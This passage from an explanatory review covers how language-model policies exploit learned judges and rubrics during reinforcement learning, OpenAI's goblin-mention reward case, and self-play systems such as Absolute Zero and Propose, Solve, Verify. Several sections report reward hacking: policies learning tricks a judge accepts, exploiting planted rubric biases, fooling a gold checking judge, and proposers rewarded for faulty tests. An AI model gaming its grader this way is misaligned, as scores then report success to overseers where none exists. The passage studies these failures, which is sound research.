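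The policy rarely produced these tricks before any special training. They made up only 19 of 174,760 answers, so a 300-step run would contain about eight. To get enough, Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on data that included the tricks, which made up about a quarter of the examples in most runs and 3–4% in the six with pairs. Without this fine-tuning, no trick took over within 300 steps. Policies can find tricks without it, as they did in the runs that Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues describe, but the method has not yet predicted any of those cases.

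Exploitation happened only on hard problems. When the judge accepts about 20% of the answers in a group of eight, an accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.9, compared with about 0.7 when it accepts 64%. Training therefore reinforces a trick much more strongly when few honest answers succeed, which supports the earlier suggestion that a grader's faults do more harm on difficult tasks.

Exposure predicts only which trick takes over first. In several runs, a trick that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one. Blocking a trick also tended to lead to another. In two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that had won before, a different one took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. The study used one small policy, and a more capable one might find tricks that nobody has listed. But measuring exposure takes little effort, and Qwen3.8-27B, one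 of the newer judges they audited, accepted so few of the tricks that they saw no point in training against it.

### The resemblance to the attacks on Go programs

These tricks resemble the ring-shaped groups that beat KataGo. Ordinary play seldom reaches either weakness, so strong average results don't reveal it. A dedicated optimiser with a fixed target can find it, and fixing the known version may leave similar ones open. Both exploits can also look absurd to a person, who would never mark "{" as a solution or let the ring be captured.

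Zhou's result fits the comparison with the Go adversary less well. The judge accepted about 65% of wrong answers before any training, so the policy only had to exploit a common weakness more often. The errors also transferred to other judges more easily than the Go adversary transferred to other programs, which it beat in only a few percent of games.

The consequences differ too. KataGo's losses show up in the final score, but when a policy exploits its judge, the score reports success.

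### Rubrics

For open-ended tasks, developers can break a judgement into smaller ones with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks one at a time. A medical rubric might give points for asking about other medicines and for saying when to see a doctor. Each criterion is easier to judge than the whole answer, but the total can be wrong if the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet or if the rubric leaves out something important.

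The studies in Gupta and Joshi's review found problems with both judges and rubrics. A weak judge credited 10% of the criteria that a panel of frontier models had marked as unmet on medical rubrics, and 20% on science ones. During training with the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. Training with a strong judge showed no such trend, but judges that didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts, so better marking evidently didn't fix a poor rubric. Writing the rubric with a good answer at hand seems to help, since policies trained that way scored 35.9 on a health benchmark, compared with 32.0 for those trained on rubrics written without a reference answer.

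When researchers planted eight biases in rubric judges, policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. Judges that reason before deciding gave better protection in one sense, but the policies then learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger "gold" judge meant to check the result. A rising gold score is evidence of improvement only if the gold judge doesn't share the training judge's weaknesses.

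### Judging formal proofs

Lean checks whether a formal proof is valid, but it gives a nearly finished proof no more credit than a hopeless one. A learned judge could reward partial progress, which would help on hard theorems. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current models can serve as such judges. The benchmark has 250 pairs, each with a valid Lean proof and an invalid one. The invalid proofs include some with one small change, some with comments that defend the faulty reasoning, and some that use Python code instead of Lean.

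Claude Opus 4.5 did best, giving the valid proof the higher score in 70.1% of pairs when it scored the proofs separately and picking the valid proof in 59.8% when it saw both. In the second test, a model had to choose correctly in both orders, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Among the models that specialise in writing Lean proofs, the best scored 24.4%, and some scored below 1%, probably because they nearly always chose the proof in the same position. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that skill at proving theorems doesn't carry over to judging proofs.

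Claude Opus 4.5 also generated the errors for the benchmark, which may have affected its score, and newer models may do better. The benchmark doesn't measure partial progress, since one proof in each pair is completely valid. Still, a judge that often picks the invalid proof should not replace Lean's check, and rewarding its judgments about unfinished proofs would bring back the errors that Lean avoids.

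### Goblins in ChatGPT

A reward can also go wrong without making any single answer incorrect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. The increase did not look alarming at first, but the habit grew with later models.

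The main clue was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which came with instructions to be playful. It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". A Nerdy response was therefore about 78 times as likely as any other response to use the word, assuming one mention per counted response. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the data sets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with either word. OpenAI doesn't describe the grader, but it was probably a learned one, since fixed rules are poorly suited to scoring playfulness.

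The habit spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions of the creatures grew in nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only with them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which some rewarded answers containing the creatures became training examples for later models, which then mentioned the creatures more. Consistent with this explanation, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than its predecessor, though it never had the Nerdy personality. A search of its training examples found many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

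OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit mentions of goblins. The case did little harm, but it would be hard to prevent with an ordinary judge, because a single goblin joke can be good and a judge that scores one answer at a time can't detect that thousands of other answers contain the same joke.

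## Models that set their own problems

Training a model requires a supply of problems as well as a grader. AlphaZero generated its own, because each game against a copy of itself was a new problem of about the right difficulty. Some developers try to get the same effect by having a language model act as both the proposer, which writes tasks, and the solver, which attempts them.

### One round of training

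In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on programming puzzles that the models wrote themselves. A model acting as the proposer writes a short program and an input for it. For example, the program might add up the squares of the even numbers in a list, with [1, 2, 3, 4] as the input. A Python interpreter runs the program and gets 4 + 16 = 20. That output becomes the answer key, so the proposer doesn't have to work out the answer.

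The solver may have to predict the output, or find an input that produces 20. Any such input counts, so [2, 4] would be correct. In a third kind of puzzle, the solver sees a description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and must write a program that also works on pairs it hasn't seen.

The interpreter first checks that a proposed program runs without errors and returns something. It also runs the program twice to check that the output is the same both times, and a filter rejects programs that use certain risky packages.

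The solver then attempts the task several times. If r is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is 1 − r, except that it gets nothing when r is 0 or 1. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, use a more symmetrical formula:

reward = 1 − 2|r − ½|

This gives 1 − 2 × ½ = 0 at a solve rate of 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 at a solve rate of 0.5.

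| Solve rate | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in Test-Time Self-Play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas give no reward for tasks that the solver always or never solves, because a group of identical scores provides no training signal. Pass/fail scores vary most when half the attempts succeed, which explains the peak at 0.5. Absolute Zero's formula favours harder tasks that the solver only occasionally solves.

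Training then updates the model in both roles. Valid tasks are stored, and the proposer's prompt in the next round includes a few of them and an instruction to write something different.

### Tasks that drift

In Go, the rules stay the same throughout training and only the players change. When a model sets its own problems, the tasks change too. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in the conference slides *Position*, point out that this kind of self-play is not a zero-sum game and has no Nash equilibrium to aim for. They compare it to a curriculum that writes itself. Absolute Zero is an example, since its proposer earns nothing for setting tasks that the solver always fails. The guarantees for two-player zero-sum games therefore don't apply, and the tasks may stop being useful.

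Rewarding middling difficulty is only a partial safeguard. Suppose a puzzle asks whether the checksum of a long text is odd or even. The solver can't calculate the checksum, so it guesses and is right half the time. The symmetrical formula gives this puzzle the maximum reward, although the solver learns nothing useful from lucky guesses.

The proposer can also get stuck setting problems that are too easy. In *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a student project at Stanford, Allen and Stäblein (2026) trained a small model on Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With large updates to the proposer, the puzzles became so easy that the solver almost always succeeded, and the proposer's reward fell to zero. Once every puzzle earns the same reward, training no longer moves the proposer toward harder ones.

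With smaller updates, the opposite happened. Even on solvable puzzles, the solver succeeded only 17% of the time, compared with a target of 40%. The training software also discarded a batch's solvable puzzles if there were fewer than eight, so the proposer earned a reward on only 29% of steps. The solver still improved because half its practice came from an ordinary set of puzzles. Its progress alone therefore did not show that the proposer's curriculum was working.

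Repairing the software brought the proposer's puzzles back but did not produce a better solver. The repaired version solved 46% of test puzzles on a single attempt, compared with 55% for ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set. Each version had one run and 50 test puzzles, so this is weak evidence about self-play in general. After training on about 400,000 examples, the proposer wrote almost every puzzle in the right format, but only about 20% had a solution, which shows how hard it can be to write a valid problem.

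### Answers from running code and from proofs

The grader determines what else can go wrong. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses machine-checked proofs. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement among the solver's answers, or tests written by the proposer. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model. The results in the table come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

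| System | What marks the answers | Check on the tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Running the proposer's program | The program runs, gives repeatable output and avoids risky packages | Average on coding and mathematics rose from 40.2% to 50.4% |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | A proof that the solver's program meets its specification | The specification is well formed | 25.3% on MBPP, a set of coding problems, compared with 11.0% without new tasks |
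| Self-Questioning, algebra | The most common of four answers | None beyond the difficulty reward | Linear equations rose from 44% to 60% |
| Self-Questioning, coding | Tests written by the proposer | None beyond the difficulty reward | Codeforces problems rose from 32% to 39% |
| Language Self-Play | A reward model and a quality score | The quality score | Wins against the original model rose from about 33% to 40.6% |

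Absolute Zero's 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best of the comparable models trained on human-written problems, although several of those models did better on mathematics alone. Its 15-point gain in mathematics is impressive because it practised only on its own programming puzzles. Larger Qwen models gained more, but a Llama model gained only 3.2 points, less than it gained from training on human-written mathematics problems.

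Running code gives a reliable answer key even when the puzzle is trivial. Liu and colleagues write that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to produce trivial programs that return their input unchanged. The one example that Zhao and colleagues supplied to start the process was such a program, but there is good evidence that the proposer's puzzles became harder during training. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, gave the same two models 800 puzzles from different stages of a training run, and the later puzzles were harder for both.

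Propose, Solve, Verify replaces the answer key with a formal specification, which states what a program may assume about its input and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a Rust program and any hints the proof needs, and a tool called Verus tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every allowed input. A program that works only on a few test cases should therefore fail.

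Unlike Absolute Zero, this system doesn't train its proposer, so the proposer has no reward to exploit. Instead, the system shows the proposer 12 example specifications, labelled by how often the solver succeeded on them, and asks for a new one at a chosen difficulty. The solver trains only on programs that Verus verifies. Wilf and colleagues don't penalise the rest because Verus can fail to prove a correct program correct. This fits the earlier finding that wrong rejections do little harm when a grader only selects training data.

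The largest improvement in their paper is on MBPP, where the method's pass rate was 36.8%, 9.6 times the baseline's 3.8%. That ratio overstates the method's advantage. The baseline, which trained on its own verified programs without new tasks, did worse here than an earlier method that only prompts a model with examples (6.5%). Both trained models had also practised on the test specifications, though not on human-written solutions. When they practised on a separate collection, the improvement was still large, from 11.0% to 25.3%.

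The system's performance depends heavily on the proofs. When the solver trained on all its programs, whether or not they passed, its MBPP result fell from 25.3% to 11.3%, which erased nearly all the benefit of the new tasks. Hiding the difficulty labels lowered the average across all the tests by about 6%, and showing the proposer the same examples every time lowered it by about 11%. The labels controlled difficulty only loosely, since the solver passed 55% of the time on tasks meant to be easy and 36% on tasks meant to be hard.

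A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so a wrong program can still pass if the specification is bad. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every entry. A program that always returns the largest number the computer can store would pass. If the specification's assumptions contradict each other, any program passes, as with the contradictory Lean problem described earlier. Wilf and colleagues' filter removed more than half of the proposed specifications as malformed, but it checks only their form, so it would probably miss both faults. They don't report how many tasks were trivial in this way.

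### When the model supplies the answer key

When checking an answer is about as hard as finding it, Chen and colleagues have the solver answer each question four times and treat the most common answer as correct. If the solver answers 4 × 12 with 46 three times and 48 once, training rewards the three wrong answers and penalises the right one. The proposer also gets full reward, because the answers were neither all the same nor all different.

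One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. After 20 steps, the proposer set the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver rounded 384 ÷ 104 down to 3 and answered 235, but the correct answer is about 235.7. If most of the other attempts also rounded down, training reinforced the mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can strengthen errors the model makes consistently, and that it has no safeguard against unreasonable questions.

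The model still improved on questions with known answers. Its accuracy at multiplying three-digit numbers rose from 79% to 95%. Training that rewarded only the correct answer format raised accuracy to 83%, so formatting doesn't explain most of the gain. It explains more of the gain in algebra, where accuracy rose from 44% to 55% with the format reward and to 60% with the majority reward. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best test result from each run's 100 steps.

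Training the proposer made less difference than training the solver. With a fixed proposer, the model still reached 93% in multiplication and 56% in algebra. Writing all the questions in advance worked less well because the questions were less varied, even when the model was prompted for variety.

For coding, the proposer writes five tests along with each problem and gets a reward if the solver's program passes some of them but not all. This rule can reward the proposer for writing a faulty test that makes an easy problem look difficult. A correct program passes all five tests if they are right, which earns the proposer nothing, but passes only four if one is wrong, which earns the full reward. Scores on real programming problems still rose by seven points, so faulty tests evidently did not ruin the training, but Chen and colleagues don't report how common they were.

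Language Self-Play is closer to a true game. The solver tries to raise a reward model's score and the proposer tries to lower it, so the basic version is zero-sum. But the proposer does best when the solver always fails, even if the request is impossible. In an example from the paper, after 1,000 rounds, the proposer asks for instructions to build a submarine that can dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver's reply wrongly says that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is about 11 times.

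Kuba and colleagues report that play in some experiments eventually turned into "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when they had nothing to do with programming. To fix this, they added a second score from a frozen copy of the original model, which gives up to seven points for qualities such as a clear request and a useful answer. Both players receive this score, so both gain from sensible requests and the game is no longer zero-sum.

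Kuba and colleagues say that with this score, training could continue effectively indefinitely. That is a strong claim, since the score comes from another learned judge that the players might eventually learn to fool. The measured benefit was also modest. Starting from the original model, self-play won 40.6% of comparisons when it used the quality score and 40.1% when it didn't, while ordinary training on an existing set of requests won 40.9%. Starting from the model produced by that ordinary training, self-play raised the win rate to 43.1% with the quality score but lowered it to 40.0% without it. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, so they don't directly show what people would prefer.

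### How far the gains go

A model can get better at a test by learning to solve new problems or by more reliably solving ones it already solved sometimes. Chae and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt worked. Absolute Zero's training helped when the models had only a few attempts. With hundreds of attempts or more, the models without this training did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

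This suggests that self-play mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play cannot find solutions that the original model could not produce. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. In practice, though, training can't reward a solution that never appears among the model's attempts. Their experiments also covered only two small models.

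AlphaZero improved far beyond the random moves it started with, so a weak start is not always a barrier. Even a game of Go between two very weak players has a winner, and the result carries some information. But a solver that fails every attempt at a problem learns nothing from that problem, so the proposer has to find easier ones that lead towards it.

Choosing those tasks by solve rate alone may not be enough. Chae and colleagues replaced Absolute Zero's reward with the symmetrical one that peaks at 0.5, and accuracy fell by 2%. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), the paper that accompanies Liu and colleagues' slides, offers a possible explanation. It argues that each round must contain more that the model can learn than the last, and defines this using the model P that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

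|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Here X is the training data, |P| is the length of the model's description, and the second term measures how much of the data the model still fails to predict. The search for P covers only models within a fixed limit on size and computation. The length of the best model's description measures the learnable structure in the data. Programs that return their input unchanged contain little structure, because a very short rule predicts everything. The odd-or-even checksum puzzle also contains little learnable structure for this solver, because it can do no better than guess. A reward based on solve rates would score these two cases very differently.

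Liu and colleagues recommend improving the proposer and grader along with the solver, increasing the model's capacity during training, and bringing in outside information. They found that the amount of learnable information varied a lot from round to round on three kinds of coding task. This diagnosis is useful, but it doesn't show that all three changes are necessary. Propose, Solve, Verify improved over several rounds with a fixed grader, a fixed-size model and an untrained proposer. Liu and colleagues could reply that they are concerned with improvement over a much longer period, and they cite other systems whose performance peaked early and then declined.

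### Practising for a problem that nobody can check

Although proofs are important in Wilf and colleagues' system, self-play does not always need a strong grader for the task it is meant to improve. Test-Time Self-Play trains a model to solve one difficult programming problem without checking any answer to that problem.

Suppose the problem gives a list of numbers. For each number, the solver must find the largest common divisor of any group of K numbers from the list that includes it. For the list [4, 6, 12] with K = 2, the answers are 4, 6 and 6. The proposer reads the problem and sets simpler ones that teach parts of the solution, such as counting how many numbers in the list each divisor divides. A later task might ask for each number's largest divisor that divides at least K numbers in the list, which solves the original problem.

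For each practice task, the proposer first writes a program. The model then writes a problem statement and test inputs to match what the program does, and running the program supplies the expected outputs. Writing the program first makes a mismatch between the problem statement and the expected outputs less likely. The system rejects tasks with errors, duplicate tests or outputs that never change, and penalizes the proposer 0.5 for each rejected task.

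At each step, the solver makes eight attempts at each of 48 tasks. Sixteen are new, and the other 32 are earlier tasks that it solved in 10% to 80% of its most recent set of attempts. After 50 steps, the solver attempts the original problem. The proposer and solver share a frozen Qwen3-8B model but have separate sets of small trainable additions, because training one set for both roles led to conflicting updates.

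Yoshiyama and colleagues tested this on 28 programming problems that the original model solved sometimes, but less than 70% of the time. They compared it with filtering the original model's answers, taking a majority vote among them, and revising the prompt after each failure. They also varied the check used to filter each method's final answers, from a complete set of tests to no check at all.

Test-Time Self-Play did best at every level of checker strength. Its results barely changed as the checker got weaker, while the other methods' results fell. With no checker, it raised the average share of correct answers by 35 percentage points.

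Self-play did better than majority voting when a wrong solution was more common than the correct one, because practising the parts of the problem can change which solution the model produces most often. A majority vote can't correct that kind of mistake, but it worked slightly better when the correct solution was already the most common one.

The practice tasks still have a reliable grader, because Python runs the reference programs. The method doesn't need a grader for the real goal, which matters because people often want help with problems whose answers they can't check. But this has been shown only for programming, where a model can easily create related tasks whose answers a computer can work out. Creating such tasks would be harder for medical advice or essays.

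The training also showed few signs of the drift seen elsewhere. The number of rejected tasks fell, and the solver's answers stayed varied. After an early peak, the wording of the practice tasks became less like that of the original problem, though this could simply mean that the tasks covered more specialised steps. Yoshiyama and colleagues warn that the proposer could still learn to exploit its reward. Starting afresh for every problem limits how long it has to do so, but takes a lot of compute, with 19,200 solver attempts on practice tasks for each real problem.

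The method gave almost no improvement on the nine problems that the original model solved at most 10% of the time. With the strongest checkers, it did slightly worse than filtering the original model's answers, because a good checker could pick out a rare correct solution that self-play had not made more common.
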